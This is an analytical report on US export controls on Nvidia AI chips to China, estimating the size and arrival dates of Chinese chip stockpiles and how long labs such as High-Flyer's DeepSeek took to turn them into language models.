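# How fast Chinese AI laboratories turned stockpiled Nvidia chips into frontier models

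## What are the chips, the export rules and the steps from chip to model?

Companies train large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the GPUs that matter for AI. Since 2022 the United States has restricted which GPUs can be exported to China, arguing that advanced computing helps China modernise its military and monitor its citizens. Chinese companies had bought many of these chips by then, and they bought more while the rules still allowed it. Some later trained frontier models, which are models at or near the best capability available anywhere.

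A government considering a large sale of advanced chips to another country needs at least a rough estimate of how soon better models would follow. Anyone judging an existing ban needs the same estimate, because laboratories keep training models on chips that arrived before the ban. A strong model released a year after the ban may simply be the result of those earlier deliveries.

It is usually hard to tell how long a laboratory takes to turn chips into a model, because laboratories buy chips continually and disclose little about which chips went into which model. China's stockpile of A100, A800 and H800 chips, which Chinese companies bought before US rules cut off each type, is one of the few cases where outsiders can date both the chip purchases and the resulting models. Legal sales of each type ended on a known date, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, and several Chinese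 laboratories have published the type and number of chips behind their models. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for the model it released in December 2024. Legal H800 shipments to China had stopped fourteen months earlier, so if those chips entered legally, they had been in the country for at least that long.

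This is still not a clean experiment, because labs may have used smuggled or rented chips for some of the models, and some buyers weren't planning to build a language model when they ordered their chips.

### The four chips

For this report, three numbers are enough to describe a training chip: peak speed, memory and link bandwidth. Peak speed is the most arithmetic the chip can do in a second. It depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number, and training in these years usually used 16. Memory is the amount of data the chip can store for quick access. Link bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can exchange data with the other GPUs in its server. It matters because a large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers spread it over many. These chips have to exchange results at every step of training, and they sit idle while they wait for data.

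| Chip | Launch | Peak speed at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Link bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 312 | 40 or 80 GB | 600 GB/s |
| A800 | November 2022 | 312 | 40 or 80 GB | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | March 2022 | about 990 | 80 GB | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | March 2023 | about 990 | 80 GB | 400 GB/s |

The A100 and A800 belong to Nvidia's "Ampere" generation, and the H100 and H800 belong to the next one, "Hopper". The speeds are for the versions Nvidia builds for large multi-GPU servers. Nvidia's A100 datasheet lists 624 as well as 312, but the higher figure applies only when the chip can skip a regular pattern of zeros in the data. Large training runs seldom work that way, so 312 is the right figure for them.

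The A800 is an A100 with a slower link between chips. Press reports disagree about how much slower, but Nvidia's A800 datasheet lists 400 GB/s. Lenovo built servers with the A800, and its technical publisher, Lenovo Press, gives the same figure and describes the link as the only difference from the A100. Nvidia made the H800 in much the same way, cutting the H100's link from 900 to 400 GB/s without reducing its computing speed for AI work. It also cut the chip's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for training language models. A Chinese buyer in 2023 could therefore get the full AI computing speed of the best chip on the market, with less than half the bandwidth between chips.

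A cluster, a group of GPUs networked to train one model together, also needs a network between servers, which is far slower than the links inside a server. Zhao and colleagues use a figure of 50 GB/s in each direction for the type of network card they discuss. The link speeds in the table count both directions together, so even the H800's reduced link carries 200 GB/s each way, four times as much as the card. The export rules did not change the speed of the network cards, and engineers everywhere had to plan around the slower network.

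### The rules and their dates

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, including Hong Kong, or to Russia. Nvidia disclosed this five days later in a filing excerpted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). The company estimated that up to $400 million in sales was at risk, Fortune (2022) reported. The requirement also covered future Nvidia chips that roughly equalled the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed, according to Converge Digest (2022). A chip that fell short on either measure was exempt, which allowed Nvidia to offer the A800.

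Some grace periods followed within a day. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022), Nvidia could make the exports it needed to continue developing the H100, support its American A100 customers until 1 March 2023, and fulfil A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023. TechTarget read the Hong Kong permission as covering shipments to customers outside China. That fits better with the licence requirement already in force for China than reading it as permission for another year of sales there. On TechTarget's reading, Chinese companies lost access to new A100s in August 2022, a year before the last grace period ended.

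The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued the general regulation on 7 October 2022. Its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), sets 21 October as the date for the chip controls and mentions the "company-specific restrictions" of the preceding months. This report refers to the August letter and the October regulation together as the 2022 rule. The rule required a licence, but in practice it was close to a ban because officials were to presume that they would refuse most applications.

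The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defined a restricted chip as one that met two thresholds. The first was a total transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more to and from other chips, excluding transfers to and from memory. The second was a processing score of 4,800 or more, calculated by multiplying the bit length of an operation by the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second. The A100 scores 16 × 312 = 4,992, just over the threshold, and the H100 scores close to 16,000.

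Nvidia could therefore sell a chip in China if it brought the chip under either of the two thresholds. The A800 has the same processing score as the A100, 4,992, but its link runs at 400 GB/s. Adding the 64 GB/s connection to the rest of the server brings the total to 464 GB/s, well below the threshold of 600. For a buyer who wanted to train models, a slower link was a much smaller drawback than a slower processor. A slower processor lengthens a training run in direct proportion, whereas a slower link adds time only when the chips have to wait for data. Engineers can avoid some of this waiting by having a chip process one batch while it sends the results of another. Zhao and colleagues describe DeepSeek doing this when it serves DeepSeek-V3 to users.

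A year later the US government closed the gap. The 2023 rule, which the Bureau announced on 17 October 2023, dropped the link-speed test, according to Mondaq (2023), a legal news service. Processing performance alone could now trigger the controls, and the rule added a measure of performance relative to chip area. In a filing the same day, Nvidia (2023) listed the A800 and H800 among the chips that would need a licence. The licence requirement also covered any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, so a Chinese firm could not avoid it by having an overseas subsidiary take delivery.

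The rule was due to take effect on 17 November. In its text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials responded to companies that had asked for longer notice by arguing that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chip-making tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia had finished its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some 2024 orders before the deadline. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports that on 23 October, six days after announcing the rule, the government told Nvidia that the controls on its A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S chips applied immediately, instead of after the month that buyers had expected.

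"Before the controls" therefore means a different date for each chip.

| Chip | Nvidia could sell it to China from | Until | Length of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 26 August 2022 | about 27 months |
| H100 | never in volume | 26 August 2022 | none |
| A800 | November 2022 | 23 October 2023 | about 11 months |
| H800 | March 2023 | 23 October 2023 | about 7 months |

A Chinese laboratory that trained on legally imported H800s, or its supplier, must have received them within a span of roughly seven months in 2023. For A100s the span is more than two years, so the purchase date has to come from some other record. The cutoff dates apply to shipments, not orders. If Nvidia had signed a contract for H800s but not delivered them by 23 October 2023, it could deliver them only with a licence. Neither rule required buyers to give up chips that had already arrived.

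### From order to release

Between the order and the finished model lie at least seven steps, and they have very different causes of delay.

The first step is delivery. In its filing for the quarter to April 2023, Nvidia (2023) warned investors that lead times on its own orders to suppliers had at times exceeded twelve months. Its customers did not necessarily wait that long, because Nvidia could supply them from inventory, but in a shortage much of the delay reaches them. Nvidia also said in the filing that many large customers buy through system builders and other intermediaries. A laboratory's order may therefore have gone to a server maker that already had the chips in stock, or to one that was still waiting for them.

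Then someone has to install the machines and wire them together, which takes a building with enough power and cooling for thousands of GPUs, as well as switches, cables and storage. Nvidia says in its filing that its products are parts of a complex data-centre build, in which a shortage of any one component can have wider effects. Without network switches, for example, a laboratory with two thousand GPUs has only separate servers, each able to train only small models.

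Software and test runs come next. The laboratory needs programs that divide a model among the chips, move data between them and recover when a chip fails, which happens often in a cluster of thousands. Engineers run trial jobs to find faulty parts and measure what share of the chips' theoretical speed they get. A team that has run a similar cluster can reuse most of its programs, but moving to a new generation of chip takes more work, particularly if the team wants to use features that the old chip lacked.

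Before the big run, researchers train many small models to decide which design, mixture of text and settings to use, because a mistake in the big run is expensive. This step has no natural end. A laboratory with a proven recipe may need a few weeks, and one that is inventing a new design may spend a year. Much of the work does not need the new chips, so a laboratory can do it on older or rented machines while it waits for them to arrive.

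Pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from trillions of words, used most of the computing in the main training runs of this period. In post-training, the laboratory trains the model further on examples of good answers and rewards it for correct or helpful ones, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The last step is release, which involves evaluating the model, preparing servers and, for public chatbots in China since August 2023, filing with the regulator. A company may also hold back a finished model for commercial reasons.

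The steps overlap, so the total time is not the sum of their lengths. A laboratory that has its data, code and design ready can begin pre-training soon after the cluster passes its tests. If it starts research on language models only once the chips are running, there will be a long gap between chips and model even if the laboratory has no difficulty using the chips.

### Conversion time, and when the clock starts

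Conversion time is the time between when a laboratory acquires chips and when it releases a model trained on them. This definition is imprecise because "acquires" can mean several things. For example, a hypothetical company orders GPUs in January of year 1 to run its advertising system. The chips arrive in July, and the cluster is working by October. In July of year 2, the company decides to build a language model, which it releases in March of year 3.

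| The clock starts at | Time to release |
|---|---|
| Order | 26 months |
| Delivery | 20 months |
| Working cluster | 17 months |
| Decision to build a language model | 8 months |

All four figures are correct, but they measure different intervals, so a writer who quotes 26 months and another who quotes eight may agree on the facts. The time from the order is the one to use for estimating when a newly approved sale will show up in models, though the estimate also depends on whether the buyer already has a language-model team. The time from delivery to a working cluster is a better guide to how hard the chips are to use. The eight months from the decision comes closest to what a determined laboratory would need if the hardware were already in place.

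The most natural starting point for measuring conversion time is delivery, when the laboratory has the chips. Often no delivery record exists, and the date an export rule ended legal deliveries has to be used instead. Because that is the latest the chips could have legally arrived, it gives the shortest possible conversion time. The true time may be several months longer for an H800 and two years longer for an A100. Large orders also arrive in batches, so even a well-documented delivery may be spread over a few months.

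The measured time also depends on which model counts as the end point. A company may train a modest first model on new chips mainly to learn how, then release a frontier model trained on the same machines a year later. The time to the first release measures how fast a laboratory can get a cluster working, while the time to the first frontier model also includes what its researchers had to learn in between.

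### How long a training run takes

Of all the steps, pre-training is the one that outsiders can calculate. The calculation has two parts. The first gives the amount of arithmetic, in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it reads. The six is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the model afterwards takes about four more.

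The formula counts only active parameters, which matters for mixture-of-experts models because they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Zhao and colleagues publish their own figures for computation per token for four models, which can be used to check the formula. For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives 222 billion operations and they give 250 billion. For Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, the formula gives 2,430 billion and they give 2,448 billion. The formula is about 10 percent too high for Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 19 percent too low for the older DeepSeek-V2. It leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones in the text, which makes up a larger share of the total in models with few active parameters. An error of up to a fifth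 is small enough for estimating whether a training run took weeks or years.

The second part turns arithmetic into time:

run length = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that a run achieves, commonly between 30 and 50 percent for large runs in these years. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 40 billion × 10 trillion, or 2.4 × 10²⁴, FLOP. At 35 percent utilisation, the run would take about 40 days on 2,000 H800s, about 127 days on 2,000 A800s, or about 25 days on 10,000 A100s.

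In the formula, slower links lower the utilisation but leave the peak speed unchanged. If they reduced utilisation from 35 percent to 30 in the H800 example, the run would take 47 days instead of 40. An extra week is too short to explain a conversion time of a year or more, and so is any plausible length of the main run on a cluster of this size.

Laboratories often report GPU-hours instead. One GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. The 40-day run comes to about 1.9 million GPU-hours, and dividing that by the number of chips gives the length of the run without having to guess the utilisation. A reported utilisation figure depends on which peak speed it is measured against. Hopper chips can calculate with 8-bit numbers at twice their 16-bit speed, and DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for part of DeepSeek-V3's training, so the same run can look half as efficient when measured against the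 8-bit peak. Both formulas describe a single run that goes to plan. Failed attempts and the small experiments beforehand also take chips and weeks, and laboratories seldom publish either.

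## How many chips did Chinese companies buy, and when did they arrive?

Measuring how fast labs turned chips into models requires knowing when the chips arrived, but neither Nvidia nor its Chinese customers have published a list of deliveries. The evidence consists of Nvidia's accounts, press reports based on unnamed insiders, and remarks by executives. Nvidia's accounts cover completed sales, but they do not separate A800s from H800s or name the Chinese buyers. The press reports include those details but mostly concern orders, and Nvidia never delivered a large part of what Chinese companies ordered.

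Nvidia's accounts are the best guide to timing. The table below draws on its annual report (Nvidia, 2024) and its filing for the quarter that ended on 29 October 2023, six days after the US government stopped A800 and H800 shipments. Some rows are one published total minus another.

| Period | Nvidia's revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| February–July 2022 | $3.7 billion (about $1.8 billion a quarter) | 25% |
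| August–October 2022 | $1.1 billion | 19% |
| November 2022–January 2023 | $1.0 billion | 16% |
| February–July 2023 | $4.3 billion (about $2.2 billion a quarter) | 21% |
| August–October 2023 | $4.0 billion | 22% |
| November 2023–January 2024 | $1.9 billion | 9% |

These figures cover everything Nvidia sells, including graphics cards for video games. Nvidia also counts revenue by the country where it bills the customer, which may not be where the chips end up. If a Taiwanese manufacturer bought GPUs, built them into servers and sold the servers to a company in Beijing, the revenue could appear under Taiwan.

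### A100s, from 2020 to August 2022

The A100 purchases are the hardest to count because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide, so any estimate depends on a guess about China's share. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, uses data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that China bought about 198,000. The A800 and H800 are easier to count because Nvidia made them for the Chinese market.

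Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check on the figure of 198,000 A100s. The company sold $10.6 billion of data-centre products worldwide in the year to January 2022 and another $7.6 billion in the following six months. China's share of data-centre revenue was 19 percent in the year to January 2023, and Nvidia has put it as high as a quarter at other times, according to Fortune (2024). If the share stayed in that range, Chinese customers spent roughly $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion in those 18 months. At $10,000 each, about what Chinese companies paid for A800s a year later, 198,000 A100s would have cost $2 billion. The true number could therefore be well above 198,000, although some of the money went on network equipment and other GPUs.

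Most of these chips probably reached China in 2021 and 2022. ChinaTalk notes that demand for AI chips was at its lowest in 2020, when the A100 came out. Few buyers can have been planning to build a chatbot, because OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the A100 ban. The hedge fund High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, bought about 10,000 A100s, which would be about a twentieth of ChinaTalk's total.

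### A800s and H800s, from November 2022 to October 2023

Nvidia's revenue from China fell by more than a third in the quarter when the US government banned the A100, and it stayed low for another three months. A worldwide slump in sales of gaming cards explains part of the fall. The rest is consistent with a gap in deliveries between the last A100s and the first large batches of A800s.

The gap was short because Nvidia did not have to design a new chip. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Washington think tank CSIS, told Congress that Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on A100s it had already manufactured, which permanently lowered the speed of the link (Allen, 2025, *DeepSeek*). US officials had expected a compliant chip to take years and had assumed that Chinese customers would use the V100, a much slower GPU from 2017, in the meantime. Former officials told Allen that the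 government understood by December 2022 that A800 and H800 sales would defeat its policy, but it took another ten months to stop them.

Chinese internet companies bought heavily in those months. In June 2023 the Chinese business outlet LatePost reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had ordered more than $1 billion of Nvidia GPUs since the start of the year. A second company with a cloud business, which LatePost did not name, had ordered at least 1 billion yuan's worth (about $140 million), according to the summary by TechNode (2023).

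The ByteDance figure includes chips that had not yet arrived. Pandaily's *ByteDance and Alibaba Place Massive GPU Orders with NVIDIA*, another summary of the LatePost report, says that ByteDance had "received" 100,000 A100s and H800s, but adds that the number includes pending orders. Nvidia had started producing the H800 only in March, so it could not have delivered many by June, as Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023) observed. The A100s in the report are also hard to explain, since Nvidia could no longer sell them to China. They may be chips that ByteDance ordered before August 2022, as Tom's Hardware assumed, or LatePost's source may have meant A800s.

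Two months later the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people, reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had agreed to pay $1 billion for about 100,000 A800s due in 2023, and a further $4 billion for GPUs due in 2024. Data Center Dynamics, summarising the report, adds that ByteDance already had 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and had ordered almost 70,000 A800s for 2024, for about $700 million. Compared with LatePost's figure of 100,000, that stock suggests that most of ByteDance's chips were still on order in the summer of 2023. Nvidia declined to comment, and the four companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose account appears in Inquirer Technology's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips to power AI* (2023).

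The $1 billion due in 2023 was a small part of what Chinese customers received that year. China made up 14 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the year to January 2024, or about $6.7 billion. In the final three months, which all came after the cut-off, its share was a "mid-single-digit" percentage, or roughly $0.9 billion. That leaves about $5.7 billion for February to October 2023, more than five times the Financial Times figure. That figure covered only A800s for four buyers, so H800s probably account for much of the difference.

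Allen cites a larger number, more than $9 billion of Nvidia sales to China in the year to October 2023 ($9.3 billion in Nvidia's filings), but that total includes gaming cards and other products that nobody would use to train a large model. Data-centre products made up between $6 billion and $7 billion of it, including network equipment and less powerful GPUs.

Allen told Congress that no precise figures exist. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, gives about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. Epoch AI derives its chip counts from Nvidia's reported revenue and statements about China, using estimated prices to convert dollars into chips. Its quarterly figures have wide margins of error. For the second quarter of 2023, it estimates about 26,000 A800s, with a range of 20,000 to 34,000, at an assumed price of $12,000 each.

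The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the price, which was changing. The Financial Times figures imply $10,000 per A800. In mid-2023, the price on the Chinese market jumped from about $12,400 to $15,000 in two weeks on rumours of a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's A800 Compute GPU Price Jumps 20% on Export Fears* (2023). A billion dollars buys 100,000 chips at $10,000 each, but about 67,000 at $15,000. Large companies that ordered early presumably paid less than a small firm buying from a dealer in July.

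The figure of 121,000 A800s may be too low. If the four internet companies received the 100,000 that the Financial Times described, only about 21,000 were left for every start-up, university, state laboratory and smaller cloud company in China. The newspaper's sources may have counted some H800s as A800s, which would mean more A800s were left for other buyers. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis wrote in late 2023 that Nvidia had shipped "hundreds of thousands" of the two chips to China, which fits ChinaTalk's combined total of 237,000 but would also fit a much higher one.

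It is clearer when the chips arrived than how many were bought. Of the $9.3 billion that Nvidia earned from China in the year to October 2023, 43 percent came in the last three months. H800s cannot have arrived in quantity before about June, so most of them probably entered China between June and October 2023. Counting from the October cut-off therefore usually understates the conversion time for a model trained on H800s by at most four or five months.

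### The orders for 2024

Chinese companies ordered chips for 2024 partly because they feared another ban. Responding to the Financial Times report, Nvidia told the Chinese news service Yicai that internet companies often order data-centre equipment many months ahead. Yicai's article, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* (Qian, 2023), also paraphrases experts as saying that new export controls generally do not affect confirmed orders. Buyers who believed this had good reason to order early and wait for delivery, but the 2023 rule did not protect orders already placed.

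By the end of October, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu, had ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. According to the Journal's report, as relayed by Lim (2023) in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*, Nvidia might have to cancel these orders. Nvidia later confirmed in its annual report that it had received no licences to ship the restricted chips to China.

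Of the $5 billion in the August report, the $1 billion due in 2023 had most likely arrived before the government stopped shipments on 23 October, because Nvidia had finished its Chinese orders for the year. It is unclear how much of the other $4 billion Nvidia delivered ahead of schedule before that date.

Nvidia's revenue for August to October suggests that early deliveries to China were worth a few hundred million dollars. Revenue from China almost doubled from its average in the previous two quarters, an increase of about $1.9 billion, but Nvidia's sales grew almost as fast elsewhere, and China's share of the total rose only from 21 to 22 percent. Had that share stayed the same, Nvidia would have earned about $250 million less from China that quarter. Even if the whole $1.9 billion increase came from 2024 orders, more than half of the $4 billion never arrived.

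This estimate is less secure because Nvidia's filing does not give the final destination of goods billed to customers in Singapore. Revenue from those customers was $2.7 billion in the same quarter, about three times the average of the previous two quarters. Still, a week after the ban, the Wall Street Journal's sources described more than $5 billion of undelivered 2024 orders, which would be hard to explain if Nvidia had already shipped much of the $4 billion.

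Adding the $5 billion of orders to China's stockpile therefore overstates what these four companies bought, perhaps by $3 billion to $4 billion. At $10,000 to $15,000 per chip, $4 billion would have bought between 270,000 and 400,000 A800s, or fewer chips if the orders included H800s. The immediate ban kept out computing power on the same scale as everything Chinese companies had bought in the preceding year.

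### How long companies expected their reserves to last

In November 2023 several Chinese executives told investors and journalists that the new rule would not hurt them soon. Tencent (2023) was the most specific about the type of chip. Its president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that Tencent had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China and had been the first company to order the H800. He said it had enough chips to develop its language model, Hunyuan, for "at least a couple more generations". Toh noted in CNN's *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements* that Lau did not say when Tencent had bought them.

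Tencent's operating capital expenditure, which excludes construction, rose more than fivefold from a year earlier to 6.6 billion yuan (about $900 million) in the third quarter of 2023. The company attributed the increase to GPUs and servers. This is consistent with large deliveries that summer, although a company can pay for equipment before or after it arrives.

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said a week after Tencent that Baidu's chip reserves were enough to keep improving its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for the next one or two years (Fan, 2023, *US chip export rules to have limited impact on Baidu*). Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, told Bloomberg that the start-up, then about eight months old, had bought enough chips for around 18 months (interview summarised in Nunwick, 2023, *Signal*).

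Alibaba gave no such assurance. It abandoned a plan to make its cloud division an independent company, blaming the export controls, and warned that they "may materially and adversely affect" its ability to serve customers (Fortune, 2024). Alibaba may have had fewer chips than its rivals, but it also had a particular reason to be pessimistic. Investors in a separate cloud company would have been buying a business that depends on adding computing power every year, whereas Tencent needed chips mainly to support its games, advertising and social networks.

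None of these statements can be turned into a number of chips. A training run doesn't use up a GPU, which can work for years, so an 18-month reserve means enough GPUs for what the company plans to do in the next 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI Firm Stockpiled 18 Months of Nvidia GPUs Before Export Ban* noted in 01.AI's case that larger models need more GPUs to train and still more to serve, so the length of time depends on how large the company expects its models to become. Tencent's "generation" is even vaguer, because Lau did not say how long one takes. All these companies also had a reason to overstate their reserves, since they had investors to reassure.

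The statements do show that these companies expected to train several more models on chips they already had. Tencent was preparing a mixture-of-experts version of Hunyuan at the time. A model that one of these companies released in late 2024 or even 2025 could therefore have been trained on chips delivered in 2023, even if the company had no difficulty getting them to work. Fortune reported that, by June 2024, Chinese companies were using up their inventories while firms elsewhere competed for newer Nvidia chips.

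### Who used the chips, and for what

The largest known buyers were internet companies with many uses for a GPU besides training language models. On its November call, Tencent said it had enlarged the models that choose which advertisements to show each user, and it credited them with part of a 20 percent rise in advertising revenue. It was also using AI to recommend short videos. Customers were using its Hunyuan model to summarise meetings and draft documents, which also took up chips. Lau hoped to move this work to weaker chips and keep most of the high-performance ones for training. Li said Baidu's applications could also run on less powerful chips.

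Advertising competes strongly for computing power because the return is quick and easy to measure. A Tencent executive told analysts that about 1 percent of people who see a typical advertisement click on it. Larger models, the executive said, could substantially raise both this rate and revenue. A new language model, by contrast, might earn nothing for years. Tencent was still in the early stages of designing a consumer AI assistant and was not yet considering how to charge for it.

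Companies also rented out some of the chips through their cloud businesses. LatePost found that the leading internet companies with cloud businesses had all placed large orders, and Alibaba's warning concerned its ability to serve cloud customers. Customers can still train language models on rented chips, so these chips were not all lost to AI research. But a cloud company divides its GPUs among many clients, and a laboratory that needs thousands of them on one network for two months may be unable to rent them. Cloud companies can also take chips back for their own use. Sun reports in *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage* that Lau said in November 2025 that Tencent put its own needs ahead of rental when chips were scarce.

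The chips that did train language models were also divided among many projects. Fortune (2023) cites an estimate that Chinese organisations were developing more than 130 large language models in late 2023. No company has published how it split its GPUs among research, advertising, recommendations and rental. Epoch AI treats China's buyers as a single group, so the fraction of the stockpile that was available for a frontier model is unknown.

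DeepSeek trained its frontier model DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, less than 2 percent of the estimated 116,000 in China. A national shortage of chips therefore cannot explain why no Chinese company produced such a model in early 2024. An individual laboratory may well have had too few chips, and a company with plenty may have committed them to other work.

### The size of the stockpile

ChinaTalk's estimates for the three types of chip add up to about 435,000 chips. ChinaTalk also converts them into H100 equivalents by comparing peak speeds, which gives a better idea of how much training they could support.

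| Chip | Estimated legal purchases | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Total | 435,000 | 217,000 |

The H800s make up about a quarter of the chips and more than half of the computing power, though Nvidia had only seven months to sell them. The conversion doesn't account for the slower links between chips, so it slightly overstates the performance of the A800 and H800.

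ChinaTalk gives no margin of error for this total, but its sources allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI's range for A800s in a single quarter runs from about 25% below its central estimate to 33% above it. If the same range applies to the A800 and H800 counts, and the less certain A100 count could be 33% lower or 50% higher, the total is between roughly 300,000 and 600,000 chips. The upper half of this range is somewhat more likely, because Nvidia's data-centre revenue from China is high enough to include more A100s than ChinaTalk counts, and the reported A800 orders would leave very few for smaller buyers. The range excludes smuggled chips, but Allen knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023.

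## Why did High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s take about two years to yield a language model?

High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, is a hedge fund in Hangzhou that uses computer models to choose its investments. It built its cluster of about 10,000 A100s in 2021, and DeepSeek released its first language model in November 2023. For at least half of the time in between, nobody at High-Flyer seems to have been trying to build a large language model. The engineers also had to alter the cluster before it could train one well, so the hardware may have caused some of the delay.

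### Two clusters, and why High-Flyer built them

Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded High-Flyer and later founded DeepSeek, explained his reasons in a May 2023 interview, which the journalist 于 (2023) published as *The Madness of High-Flyer*. High-Flyer set up an AI company in 2019 and built its first cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, with 1,100 GPUs for about 200 million yuan (roughly $30 million). Two years later it spent 1 billion yuan on Fire-Flyer 2, which had about 10,000 A100s. The cluster cost per GPU fell from about 180,000 yuan to 100,000. By the time of the interview, no more than five Chinese companies had over 10,000 GPUs, according to a Chinese business publication that 于 cites.

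When the interviewer credited Liang with foresight for stockpiling GPUs, he replied that the number had grown gradually, from a single card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. He said his main motive was curiosity about what AI could do. OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-3 in 2020 had convinced him that progress would take a lot of computing power. Investing alone would have needed only a few cards, he said, but High-Flyer was also researching whether one method could describe the whole financial market and whether such methods would work in other fields.

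Liang did not mention export rules as a reason. High-Flyer built the cluster in the year before the August 2022 ban, so the chips came to be seen as a stockpile only later.

Liang gave this account while recruiting researchers and looking for funders, and a story about curiosity would have appealed to the researchers at least. But it fits what a business partner told the Financial Times, as relayed by Fortune (2025). The partner remembered Liang talking about building a 10,000-chip cluster "to train his own models" without being able to explain what it would be for. Acquaintances considered it an odd hobby.

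Neither account shows that Liang planned to train a large language model in 2021. His remark about GPT-3 suggests he had the possibility in mind, but he bought hardware for much smaller models.

### A cluster for small models

High-Flyer's engineers designed the cluster mainly for models with fewer than a billion parameters, many of which recognised images, according to their paper *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024). The largest language models of the time were more than a hundred times bigger.

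Model size determines how much the GPUs have to communicate. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the GPU stores the parameter, the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with a billion parameters therefore needs about 16 GB, which fits on one of High-Flyer's 40 GB A100s with room left for the data. Each GPU can hold a complete copy of the model and work on its own share of the data, so the GPUs only have to combine their corrections at the end of each step.

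Training a model with 67 billion parameters, the size of the largest one DeepSeek released in 2023, takes more than 1,000 GB of memory. That requires at least 27 of High-Flyer's A100s, which have to pass intermediate results to each other throughout every training step.

High-Flyer saved money on these connections. It bought the A100 as a PCIe card, which plugs into a standard expansion slot, instead of the version that Nvidia puts in its DGX A100 server. In the DGX, all eight GPUs can exchange data at 600 GB/s, or 300 GB/s in each direction. High-Flyer's servers at first had no direct links between GPUs, so data passed through the server's main processor at a little over 27 GB/s per card in each direction, about a tenth of the DGX speed. The eight GPUs also shared one network card, which gave each of them about 3 GB/s to the rest of the cluster. Even A800 servers had much better connections.

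| | Fire-Flyer 2 | Nvidia DGX A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured 16-bit speed per GPU (trillion operations per second) | 220 | 263 |
| Direct links between the 8 GPUs in a server | none at first; later 600 GB/s within pairs | 600 GB/s among all eight |
| Network cards per server | 1 | 9 |
| Power per server | 2,500 W | 4,200 W |
| Switches for a 10,000-GPU cluster | 122 | 1,320 |
| Relative cost of the cluster | 50 | 100 |

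An and colleagues report that High-Flyer's system delivered 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's at half the cost. The saving came from servers that cost about 60 percent as much as Nvidia's and a network that cost less than a tenth as much. With the same money, High-Flyer could have bought only about 5,000 GPUs in Nvidia's servers.

The performance figure is harder to apply to language models. It comes from a benchmark in which each GPU multiplies large matrices, and High-Flyer's cards reached 83 percent of the DGX speed. This measures how fast the chips calculate, but training a large language model also depends on how fast they communicate, which was the cluster's weak point.

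### What the engineers changed

High-Flyer's engineers wrote some of the software that made up for the weak connections before the company began work on language models. Nvidia's standard program for combining the GPUs' corrections ran slowly on High-Flyer's servers, partly because their AMD processors lacked a feature that speeds up transfers between GPUs and the network card, so the engineers wrote a replacement, HFReduce. Each GPU copies its corrections to the server's main memory, where the processor adds them up. The servers then exchange these sums over the network, and each processor sends the final result back to its GPUs.

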